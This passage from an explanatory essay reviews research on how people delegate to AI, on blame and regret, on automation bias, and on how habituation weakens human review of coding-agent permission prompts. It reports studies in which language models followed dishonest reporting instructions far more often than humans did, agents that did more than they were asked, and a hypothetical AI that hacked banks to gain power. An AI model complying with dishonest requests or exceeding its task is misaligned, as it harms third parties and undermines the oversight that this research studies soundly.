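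These people misjudged their scores, but that does not mean they relied on ChatGPT too much. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.7, slightly higher than the average for people who used it in either experiment. In the first experiment, 59% of participants described trusting it heavily, often pasting in the question and accepting the answer without further thought, and their scores were about average. Under the delegation rule, they had saved a lot of effort with no apparent loss of accuracy.

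Knowing more about AI did not make people better judges of their own performance. In both experiments, those who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated their scores slightly more. The correlations were only about 0.2, and people may also have overestimated their technical understanding.

Fernandes and colleagues also looked for the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which the least able people overrate themselves most. In the original 1999 study, students in the bottom quarter placed themselves at the 62nd percentile on average. If this were common, the people with most to gain from delegating would see the least need for it. Among AI users, the lowest scorers still overestimated themselves more than the highest scorers did, but the difference was smaller than among people without AI. Using a statistical model, the researchers attributed this difference to a general optimism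 that everyone shared.

### What workers report

Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft surveyed 319 knowledge workers, such as programmers and social workers, whose jobs are largely solving problems. Each described three occasions when they had used generative AI at work and how much critical thinking they had done. People who trusted the AI's accuracy more reported less critical thinking (Al-Sibai, 2025, *Study Finds That People Who Entrust Tasks to AI Are Losing Critical Thinking Skills*).

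The survey could not fully support the headline, because it did not measure anyone's skills or follow anyone over time. It recorded what people remembered about their own thinking. Such memories are also metacognitive judgements, and may be as unreliable as the score estimates above. Someone who found a task easy may remember thinking less about it than she did. Trust in the AI may have led people to think less, but they may also have trusted it more on tasks that needed little thought.

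Lee and colleagues found the reduction particularly in routine and lower-stakes tasks, where less checking is appropriate under the delegation rule anyway. A social worker who skims an AI's summary of a meeting but studies its draft of a child protection report divides her effort sensibly. To find out whether the workers checked too little, the researchers would have needed to know how often the AI was wrong and how much harm its errors did.

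### Taking credit for the machine's work

People can also mistake information available through a tool for their own knowledge. Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015) found signs of this in nine experiments with search engines. They asked people questions such as how a zip works. Half looked up the answers online, and the researchers gave the other half the same answers directly. Everyone then rated how well they could explain unrelated topics without help. Those who had searched rated themselves higher, even when their searches had turned up nothing useful. *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability* (Eliseev and Marsh, 2023) reports four experiments that repeated the finding.

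AI might produce a stronger illusion because it supplies finished work. As *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) points out, a novice's essay usually reads like a novice's, which gives the writer some idea of her ability. With AI, she can produce an essay that looks like an expert's while knowing no more than before.

Someone who takes credit for this success may decide that she no longer needs the machine, and the illusion then slows delegation as other kinds of overconfidence do. The delegation rule suggests that this depends on how much effort each option takes. Suppose the gardener delegates and checks, and assumes that she would achieve the same error rate, *e*(1 − *d*), alone. She then compares a cost of *k + e*(1 − *d*)*L* for working alone with *c + e*(1 − *d*)*L* for delegating and checking. The losses from errors are the same, so she chooses whichever takes less effort. Preparing a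 return costs her £10 of effort and checking one costs £4, so she will keep delegating.

A radiologist might decide differently if checking an AI's reading of a scan took her slightly longer than reading the scan herself. Greater accuracy would then be the only reason to use the AI. If she took credit for that accuracy, she would see no reason to keep using it, and her patients would be worse off. This mistake therefore slows delegation mainly where the AI improves the result without saving work.

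People who take credit for an AI's work could also fail to notice that they have delegated a decision. If an AI chooses a job candidate and a manager changes a few sentences of the recommendation, she may believe that she wrote it. She then won't see that she has handed over the decision, and so won't consider taking it back. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) describes a similar failure among students who had practised with unrestricted access to a language model, and who did not recognise that they later did worse in an exam without it.

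People also seem to use AI more than they expect to. In the experiments behind *The efficiency-gain illusion*, people said they would use AI for 33% of tasks on average, but the actual rate was 47%. For the easier versions of the tasks, such as adding 27 and 56 or naming the colour that white and black make when mixed, they said 20% and the actual rate was 38%. Surveys that ask people how much they delegate may therefore give figures that are too low. However, people could underestimate their use of AI without taking credit for its answers.

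Fernandes and colleagues' first experiment offers some evidence that people do not take this credit. Before the test, participants expected to solve 11.6 of the 20 problems without AI, and afterwards they still thought they would have solved 11.6. That estimate was somewhat optimistic, but working with ChatGPT had not raised it, and they credited ChatGPT with almost five extra correct answers. They also thought ChatGPT would have solved about 18 problems alone, when its true average was 13.7. They overrated ChatGPT more than they overrated themselves, which would encourage them to delegate.

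They had just typed each question into a separate chat window, though, so it was obvious which part the AI had done. This is harder to tell when suggestions appear inside an email or spreadsheet as someone works. Researchers could test this by asking people which parts of a finished report were their own idea and comparing their answers with the software's log.

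## Avoiding responsibility and regret

A wrong tax return costs the gardener £200 whoever prepared it. But she may feel worse about her own mistake than about the machine's, in which case delegating lowers the loss she expects to feel without making her returns more accurate. Suppose her own mistake would bother her as much as losing £200, and the machine's only as much as losing £100. With these values of *L* in the delegation rule, she would delegate to a machine that got up to 60% of returns wrong, instead of 30%. She would also stop checking its work once its error rate fell below 5%, instead of 2.5%.

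This isn't necessarily irrational, because avoiding regret is worth something to her. But she is making a mistake if she forgets that the tax office will charge her the same penalty either way. If the return is a client's, she feels less guilt, but the client pays for the extra errors.

### Regret about one's own choices

In *Delegating Decisions*, Steffel and Williams distinguish regret from disappointment. People are disappointed when something turns out worse than they hoped, whatever the cause, but they feel regret when they think they are to blame. So people who delegate a decision have less to regret, though they can still be disappointed by the result.

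In a pilot study, 196 people imagined that an ice cream shop had only their fourth and fifth favourite flavours, and that they disliked the one they got. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their responsibility at 5.9 if they had picked the flavour themselves and 4.5 if they had asked the server to pick. Across eight experiments, people delegated difficult choices regardless of how important the choice was or how much the other person knew. Expected regret led directly to delegation, while expected disappointment contributed indirectly.

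### Choosing for someone else

Northeastern University's *New research explores why people 'pass the buck'* describes earlier experiments, from 2016, by Steffel, Williams and Jaclyn Perrmann-Graham on choices that affect other people. In one, participants imagined that they or their boss needed a hotel for a business trip. They could choose the hotel themselves or leave the choice to an office manager. They were more likely to delegate when the room was for the boss, especially if all the options were unappealing two-star hotels. Across several kinds of decision, people were two or three times as likely to delegate an unappealing choice when it affected someone else as when it affected only themselves.

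People delegated partly because they feared blame. They delegated more when the boss would know who had made the booking than when the boss wouldn't. But even when the boss would never find out, they delegated more than when they were booking for themselves, so they also wanted to avoid feeling responsible if someone else had a bad night.

They avoided passing the choice to someone junior, or to anyone if they would remain officially responsible. They also didn't flip a coin or put the decision off in the same way, perhaps because neither gives the responsibility to anyone else. If people think that an AI system, like a coin, can't take responsibility, this motive should do little to make them use it. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno observe that doctors and lawyers work within systems of accountability, while a language model has no professional responsibility or legal liability.

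### A game about blame

In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) measured how much blame people can escape by delegating. They put students in groups of four to share 20 points, worth about $2.40 each. Player A could choose a fair split, with 5 points for everyone, or an unfair one, with 9 points each for A and B and 1 each for the other two. A could also leave the choice to B, who then had to make it. Afterwards, one of the other two could give up a point to take away up to seven points from the others.

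When player A chose the unfair split, A lost an average of 4.3 points as punishment. When A delegated the choice to player B and B chose the unfair split, A lost only 1.3 points and B lost 4.0. Delegating therefore reduced A's punishment by about 70%, even though A could have guaranteed a fair split.

The players seem to have understood this, since only 17% of them delegated when nobody could punish, compared with 56% when somebody could. Delegating also earned the most, with an expected 5.9 points after punishment, compared with 4.8 for choosing the fair split and 4.7 for the unfair one. In a version with ten rounds, delegation became more common over time and the punishments stayed much the same.

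Letting A delegate most clearly changed who took the blame, and had little effect on the split. When punishment was possible, 39% of groups ended up with the unfair split if A could delegate and 38% if A couldn't. Each figure comes from fewer than 40 groups, so a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed.

In another version, A could delegate only to a computerised die, which produced the unfair split 40% of the time, as often as the human delegates had chosen it. Players lost 4.6 points when they chose the unfair split themselves and 3.0 when the die produced it. Delegating to the die reduced the punishment by about a third, roughly half the reduction from delegating to a person. Fewer players delegated to the die (39%) than to a person, though the difference could be due to chance.

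### When the delegate is a machine

People use AI because they expect it to be good at something, which they wouldn't expect of a die. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2021) tested delegation to a machine more capable than a die. In the study, 149 people solved logic puzzles, then decided whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another participant's pay. The delegate was another person for some and an algorithm for the rest. The researchers had programmed the algorithm to make as many mistakes as the people in the room. Participants could then reward or punish the person who had made this decision for them.

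Participants treated the delegator more leniently when a machine delegate failed than when a human delegate did. When the delegate succeeded, they treated the delegator the same in both cases. This seems to conflict with the result for the die, but the games differed in ways that may matter. Bartling and Fischbacher's players profited from the unfair split, while nobody in the puzzle experiment gained from a wrong answer. The puzzle participants could also punish only the delegator, so a human delegate could not take the punishment instead.

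People delegated to the machine about as often as to a person, even though others forgave a machine's failure more easily. They apparently did not foresee this leniency, and their choices seemed to depend on which option would be better for the participant whose pay was at stake.

The difference may also be small, or even go the other way, when a machine only gives advice. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), people judged someone who had been advised to behave generously and had done so. They placed slightly more of the responsibility on a human adviser than on an AI (average scores of 37.5 and 35.0), but they did not punish people any less for following a human's advice than an AI's.

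### Getting a machine to cheat

Delegation can also let someone profit from a lie without directly telling it. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a standard measure of cheating. Participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned a cent for each point they reported, so someone who rolled a two could earn four extra cents by reporting a six.

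Some people reported the rolls themselves. Others had a simple program report for them, and the researchers varied how these people could instruct it. In the first study, 597 people could not choose whether to delegate. In the second, 801 people could, and those who delegated were honest at almost the same rates as in the first.

| Who reported | What the participant decided | Participants who were honest |
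|---|---|---|
| The participant | What to report for each roll | About 95% |
| A program following rules | Which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A program trained on examples | Which of three sets of past reports to train it on: accurate, sometimes too high or always six | About 50% |
| A program with a goal | Where to set a dial between “maximize accuracy” and “maximize profit” | About 15% |

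This is probably because people want to think of themselves as honest. Someone who writes the rule "if the die shows two, report six" can hardly deny that she has ordered a lie. If she turns a dial towards profit, she can tell herself that she only asked for a good result and the program worked out how to get it. She might never have given the explicit order, but the dial gets her the same money. Köbis and colleagues call for designers to avoid ways of instructing machines that let people easily claim not to know what the machine will do.

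The 15% figure probably overstates the effect. The dial had seven settings and only the one at the accuracy end counted as honest, so people who picked a setting at random would have been counted as honest about 14% of the time. Some may have thought a middle setting was a sensible compromise. The main results held when the researchers looked at the size of the reported rolls instead, so the way they sorted people into honest and dishonest can't fully explain them.

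The researchers had expected more people to delegate the task when they could cheat indirectly by giving vague instructions, but about half delegated it whichever method of instruction was available.

### Who obeys a dishonest order?

People now mostly instruct AI in ordinary language. Köbis and colleagues therefore asked 390 people to write instructions telling a human and a language model how to report die rolls. By participants' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, similar to the share for written rules, and participants asked for no more cheating from the model than from the human.

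When a writer wanted the highest possible payout whatever the die showed, about half of the human agents who received the instructions refused and reported honestly, even though they lost money by disobeying. Language models complied far more often. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so 98% of the time, and Llama 3.3 did so 79% of the time.

In a second task, people had to declare income instead of dice rolls, and a 35% tax on the declared income went to the Red Cross. People intended the machine to declare 82.9% of their income and the human 85.0%, so here they did ask the machine to cheat slightly more. The models again obeyed fully dishonest requests much more often than the human agents did, though less often than in the dice task.

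Warnings reduced the cheating but usually did not end it. The most effective warning was an explicit ban on misreporting, added to the end of the user's instructions. A general reminder about fairness was less effective. This is a problem for developers because they can't write a separate ban for every possible lie. Newer models have replaced these four, so the exact rates may be out of date.

A dishonest manager who relies on staff needs someone willing to go along with her, and she may hesitate to ask. An obedient machine removes that obstacle. Even so, 74% of participants in both of these studies said they would rather do the task themselves in future, including most of those who had cheated. By contrast, *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports more cooperative behaviour with delegation in a game where a group must contribute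 enough money to avoid a shared loss.

### How others judge a vague instruction

Giving an AI vague instructions may protect people from others' blame as well as self-blame. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, had people read about an AI system that hacked bank accounts and rate from 0 to 100 how much they blamed the system and its user. When the user had told the AI to make money by hacking, the average rating was 87 for the user and 47 for the AI. When the user had only told it to make money, the average was 50 for the user and 74 for the AI.

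Leaving out the method therefore cut the user's blame by 37 points. That may be fair, since the user in the second story had asked for nothing illegal. The experiment did not include a user who suspected what the AI would do and preferred not to ask, as some of the people who turned the dial towards profit did.

### Objections to machines making moral decisions

Many people think that some decisions should never go to a machine. *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) summarises 2018 experiments by Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray, who found that people disliked machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war, even when the decisions turned out well. The proposed reason is that people think machines cannot fully think or feel. People objected less when humans oversaw the machine.

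People who judge a decision from outside may have different preferences from those who have to make it. Hüholt and Szech gave participants a real choice between two donations, one paying for a mosquito net for one child and the other for vitamin A supplements for seven. Participants could make the choice themselves or delegate it, and anyone who delegated would never learn which charity received the money. The researchers told them nothing about how good the delegate was, and carried out one donation in every ten.

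Most participants made the moral choice themselves, but they were more willing to leave it to an AI than to a stranger. Among 800 people, mostly students, 17% delegated when the delegate was an AI and 7% when it was another participant. In larger German and American samples, the figures were 28% and 18%.

Responsibility seems to explain part of this difference. People who delegated reported feeling less responsible than those who didn't, particularly if they had delegated to an AI. In the larger samples, making the donation real instead of hypothetical raised delegation to the AI from 26% to 30% but lowered delegation to a person from 21% to 16%. Participants who could delegate to the AI also rated it as better able to make such decisions when the donation was real (2.8 out of 5, compared with 2.6 when it was hypothetical). Hüholt and Szech think people talk themselves into a better opinion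 of the AI to justify letting it choose.

These shifts are small, however, and participants who delegated to the AI more often gave a reason other than avoiding responsibility. In the student study, 44% of them said it would make a better decision, and only 19% mentioned handing over responsibility. For those who delegated to a person, the figures were 4% and 44%. People may avoid responsibility without admitting it or noticing it. But some may have delegated simply because they thought a computer would be better at comparing charities.

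Earlier experiments with real money produced different results from this one. Gogoll and Uhl found in 2018 that people were reluctant to delegate to a machine when the result affected somebody else's pay, and Feier and colleagues found no difference between machines and people. The tasks differed, so these results do not show that the objection is fading.

### Taking the blame for a machine

Some people get more blame when they use machines. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the people inside. When an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame, even if she had little control over what happened, and this protects the system and the company behind it.

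In one of Carro and Lagnado's stories, an AI decided for itself to seek power and hacked banks to pay for it. Participants gave the user an average blame rating of 49, even though the user had set neither the goal nor the method. This was almost the same as the rating for a user who had asked the AI to make money. When the researchers swapped the roles of human and AI in other stories, participants consistently saw the human as more of a cause than the AI, even when both had done the same thing.

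The law can also shift blame back to people, because a machine cannot pay damages. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), 199 Americans acted as jurors in cases of accidental harm involving AI, such as the loss of a company's data. Each juror divided the fault between the victim, the company that supplied the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. Some 36% of jurors assigned part of the fault to the AI in at least one of their two cases. The researchers then told all the jurors that an AI cannot legally be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again.

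In 73% of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI, some of its share went to the user, the victim or both on the second attempt, rather than all to the supplier. One juror had first given 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the supplier, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI, then gave 25% to the victim, 30% to the supplier and 45% to the user. Some increase is expected because the remaining shares have to add up to 100%. After allowing for this, the user or victim still took on extra blame in 27% of verdicts, and the user did so in about 17%. The cases did not focus on users who had little control, so they are only indirect evidence for Elish's idea.

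Someone who expects to be blamed for a machine's mistakes has a good reason to make the decision themselves or check the machine's work carefully. But the person who decides to use the machine may not be the one who gets blamed. A manager might install a system that approves loans and require a clerk to sign off on each one. If customers and courts then blame the clerk for bad loans, the manager has less to lose by automating, and the clerk may have no say in whether the system is used.

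## Supervising a machine that is usually right

The clerk who signs off on each loan can stop a bad one only if she notices it. Most of the system's decisions will be sound, so she will usually find nothing wrong when she checks. In practice, the chance of catching an error, *d*, depends on how often errors occur, what else the checker has to do and how many similar decisions she has already approved, although the delegation rule treated *d* as fixed.

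### Wrong instructions and silent failures

Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, divides automation bias into errors of commission and errors of omission. People make a commission error when they follow a machine's wrong instruction without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it. They make an omission error when they miss a problem because the machine did not report it. The clerk would make a commission error by approving a bad loan the system recommended, and an omission error by overlooking a forged payslip it had not flagged.

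Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both in an experiment published in 1999. They gave 80 students a simple flight simulator. Each student had to keep a symbol on a moving target, press a button when passing certain points on a map and respond when any of four gauges went into the red. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions. The researchers told these students that the gauges and map were always right but the aid was not. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

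Students with the automated aid missed 41% of the events it did not report, while students without it missed 3% of them. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. Only one of them rejected all six wrong instructions, and almost a quarter followed all six.

These students underrated the aid. On average they thought it announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%. That belief gave them good reason to keep watching the gauges. So correcting people's beliefs about a machine's accuracy may not be enough to make them check it.

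The aid still improved the students' overall performance because it was right most of the time. They responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events with it and 84 without it. Whether the aid is worth using depends on which events people miss, since one missed engine fire would matter more than five extra radio calls made on time.

Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which a warning system gave a false alarm of an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that a real fire would also show on five other indicators, but virtually all the pilots shut the engine down. Afterwards, they said that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

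### Steady reliability and divided attention

People may stop watching a machine because they see no reason to. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people do four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system looked for malfunctions, and they were supposed to step in when it missed one. The system's reliability stayed high for some people, stayed low for others, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for the rest.

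After about 20 minutes, people were much worse at catching a system's failures if its reliability stayed constant than if it kept changing. But when watching the system was their only task, people caught its failures very efficiently, however reliable it was. A later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), also links complacency to other tasks competing for a person's attention.

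Some of this is sensible, since any attention given to the monitor is taken from the steering. But it is a problem for employers because they often automate a task so that their staff can do something else. A clerk who only reviewed loans might catch most of the bad ones, but she will probably catch fewer if her manager also has her answer the phones.

### Why rare errors are easy to miss

As a machine becomes more accurate, its errors become rarer, and people often miss rare things. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, studied this with tasks like looking for knives in luggage. When they reduced the share of searches that contained a target from 50% to 1%, people missed 30% of targets, up from 7%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. In a search game described in the Association for Psychological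 Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

Experts have the same difficulty. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a separate session, where half the cases had cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher share of these cancers in their daily work than in the separate session.

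In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 results from 29 publications. They found that when targets became rare, people wanted more evidence before they reported one. They found no consistent change in how well people could tell targets from other things.

Demanding more evidence can be reasonable when problems are rare. Suppose that a suspicious shape shows up in 80% of bags that contain a knife and 10% of bags that don't. If half of all bags contain a knife, a bag with this shape has an 89% chance of containing a knife. If only one bag in a hundred does, the chance is about 7%. A screener who lets more of these bags through when knives are rare is responding correctly to the odds, though she should still open them if missing a knife is much worse than a needless search. Similarly, an odd figure in the gardener's tax return is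 less likely to be an error when the machine is wrong 1% of the time than when it is wrong 20% of the time.

The laboratory results may also exaggerate the problem. Caruso and colleagues found a larger effect when people learned after every search whether they had been right, feedback they rarely get at work. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which may mean that small studies that found no effect went unpublished.

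Screeners may also miss rare targets because their minds wander, not because they are weighing the odds. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) recorded how often 60 people's minds wandered while they searched for common or rare targets, and concluded that wandering attention causes most of the misses.

### Doctors with faulty advice

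Training might be expected to protect professionals. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. The doctors then diagnosed six fictional patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations.

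Doctors who received the error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received the faulty set scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the difference on those cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

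This difference reflects both the harm done by bad advice and the loss of good advice, because the other doctors received good advice on the same three cases. Even a doctor who ignored every faulty recommendation would have lacked that help. A third group working without AI would have separated the two effects. The trial also had no untrained doctors, so the course may have reduced the doctors' errors without eliminating them.

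*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study that shows more directly how wrong advice affects professionals. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms and showed them suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggested ratings were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
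|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped considerably, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. As in Shaw and Nave's experiment, the planted errors were far more common than errors from a good product would be, so the figures are a poor guide to how many patients a real product would harm.

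### Clicking "approve"

AI agents have made supervision an everyday task for programmers. A coding agent writes and runs commands on the user's computer, and many products ask for permission before each command that might do damage. An agent can produce dozens or hundreds of these prompts a day. Users may then become habituated, meaning they respond less and less to a prompt they have seen many times.

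Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval.

A high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. If 99% of commands are harmless, a user who reads every one carefully should approve 99% of them. Plans may also deserve more rejections than commands, because a user might reject a plan simply because she prefers another approach, but she has little reason to refuse a harmless command. The figures do show that the same people will object when they are asked about something they have reason to reject.

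Many users avoid the prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and this share was rising by about one percentage point a week. About 62% had at some point bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

Users may approve an agent's actions without looking even if they don't trust it. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said that they had become less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped a review when they were in a hurry. If a product learned from past approvals which actions to allow in future, it would treat a tired user's clicks as considered decisions.

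Some prompts also don't give users enough information to judge them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that the way users reviewed actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 the user approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt didn't give enough information. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains, which the user can't find out by reading the prompt more carefully.

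### A test with dangerous commands

To measure how well people review these prompts, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding task. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Approving it did not run anything dangerous. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts.

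Even early in a session, testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, so most of the failure was there from the start. Some testers may not have recognised the danger, and others may not have been reading. The fall in detection later in the session looks like habituation, but it could also reflect which testers saw the late prompts. Those who clicked quickly would have seen more prompts in the same time. If they were also less careful, the detection rate would have been lower for late prompts even if nobody's attention had declined. Anthropic does not say whether it assigned the position of the dangerous command at random.

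The testers also worked in an environment built for the study rather than on their own projects, so they had little to lose by approving everything without reading it. They knew someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful, but they did not know the study was about permission prompts. A programmer whose own files were at risk might well catch more than 13.6%.

Anthropic also has an interest in the result. It published the study to support replacing most of its product's permission prompts with an automated check, which it says makes its models more practical for long tasks. The check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not make them safe, but notes that the check would still have let 11% through.

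When an automated check replaces the prompts, users delegate the checking as well as the work. If the automated check catches 89% of dangerous commands and a person catches 14%, delegating both is sensible under the delegation rule, and it also saves effort. But users who no longer see the commands have to judge the check by its reputation, as the gardener judged the tax software.

### Code reviewers over seven months

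Better evidence of change over time comes from people doing their ordinary work. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for public software projects. A reviewer can approve a proposed change, ask for corrections or just comment. The researchers compared the earlier half of each person's reviews with the later half.

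The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. About 52% of the reviewers came to approve more often, 28% less often, and the rest did not change. Their comments on the code fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. The reviewers whose approval rate rose most tended to cut their comments most.

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations: reviewers may have learned to trust the agents for good reason, they may have been overloaded, or they may have stopped looking closely. They think the fall in comments suggests that reviewers read less carefully. But reviewers also have less to comment on when the code is better. The study did not measure code quality, and the companies behind the agents updated them during the seven months, so the results cannot show whether reviewers became less careful or the code improved.

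The proposed changes did not get smaller, so simpler work does not seem to explain the rise in approvals of agents' code. In the same projects, the approval rate for code written by people fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, so reviewers had not become more lenient about everything. Approval of agents' code was more closely linked to how many reviews a person had done than to the date. If better agents fully explained the rise, the date should have mattered more. Experienced reviewers might still have had good reason to approve more, for example if they had learned which jobs to give an agent and how to describe them.

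Reviews did not get quicker, either. The typical time between submitting a change and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Yu and colleagues suspect that changes waited longer in a queue, since the figure includes the time before anyone looked at them. Even in the later half, reviewers approved fewer than two in five changes.

### Fewer errors, worse checking, more work

Less careful checking does not have to cause more harm if the machine improves at the same time. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a month for a small company and 50 of them are errors. The employee who reviews them catches 60%, so 20 get through. A better version of the agent makes only ten errors in 1,000 actions. Because the employee rarely finds anything, they pay less attention and catch only 15% of the errors, so eight or nine get through.

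| Situation | Actions | Errors | Share caught | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 1,000 | 50 | 60% | 20 |
| Better agent, worse checking | 1,000 | 10 | 15% | 8.5 |
| The same, with ten times the work | 10,000 | 100 | 15% | 85 |

With the same amount of work, the company is better off because 8.5 errors get through instead of 20. Even if the employee stopped checking altogether, only ten would get through. The improvement in the agent outweighs any loss of attention here because the employee never caught more than 80% of errors.

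But a better agent also gets more work. If the company gives it ten times as many actions, 85 errors get through. If the employee still caught 60% of errors, only 40 would get through, so the decline in checking accounts for 45 of the 85. The rate of uncaught errors has still fallen from 2% of all actions to 0.85%, and the company may accept 85 errors in return for ten times as much work. It should be less willing to do so if a single error could delete its customer records.

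These figures are only an illustration, and nobody has measured how quickly people's checking declines as an agent improves. But they show why a company cannot use an agent's error rate alone to judge whether its supervision is adequate. It also needs to know how many errors its reviewers catch and how much work the agent does.

### What restores checking

The simplest remedy is to ask people fewer and better questions. One plan can replace fifty prompts, and a user can compare it with what she wanted done. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that large companies that build agents are moving beyond a choice between approving and refusing. It lists methods such as reviewing plans before the agent starts, letting people change a proposed action, and flagging irreversible actions. With Amazon's Bedrock Agents, for example, a developer can have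 certain actions handed back to a person, who can correct the details before the actions go ahead.

Plan review has limits. Anthropic's 39% figure shows that users reject many plans, but not that they reject the right ones. An agent may also depart from a plan after the user approves it. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than they were asked to do. Warnings about irreversible actions would cover some of these cases, if they were rare enough that people kept reading them.

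Designers can also discourage quick acceptance of the machine's answer by making people think before they see it, using what psychologists call cognitive forcing functions. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and her colleagues tested three of these with 199 people. One made people decide for themselves first, one made them wait for the AI's suggestion, and one showed the suggestion only if they asked. Taken together, the three designs reduced overreliance more than showing an explanation alongside the suggestion did.

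However, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, so a company that competes for users has a reason to leave them out. The designs also gave less help to people who don't enjoy thinking hard, who may need it most. And they take time on every decision, including the many where the AI is right. Under the delegation rule, the extra time is worthwhile for a bank transfer or a diagnosis, but probably not for each of the hundred small commands that a coding agent runs in an afternoon.

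In the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, forcing functions and second opinions made people better at accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. Explanations that gave similar examples or listed the features behind the AI's answer had no effect. Showing how uncertain the AI was also had no effect, although Steyvers and colleagues had found that this can correct readers' beliefs. Knowing more about a machine's accuracy does not always change how people use its advice, as Skitka's students also showed.

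A newer trial combined general and specific warnings. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases with help from ChatGPT-5.1, whose recommendations contained planted errors in three cases. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light showing how accurate each recommendation was likely to be, which the researchers calculated from the judgements of three other language models. Doctors who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher, though the confidence interval ran from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

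The other models did part of the checking for these doctors by marking doubtful recommendations with a red light, so the doctors did not necessarily check more themselves. The lights could still be very useful, because they let doctors spend their effort where errors are likely. They would fail where all the models make the same mistake, and doctors might stop reading the green cases after a long run of accurate green lights.

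Research on rare targets suggests that attention is hard to restore by other means. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier project that tried seven remedies, including slower responses and searching in pairs. The only one that worked was inserting short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right, but this also produced more false alarms. A company could similarly plant known errors among an agent's actions and tell reviewers which ones they had missed. This would at least measure *d*, but it might not improve it much, because in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, adding planted cases did not lead to more cancers being detected than having two people read each scan.

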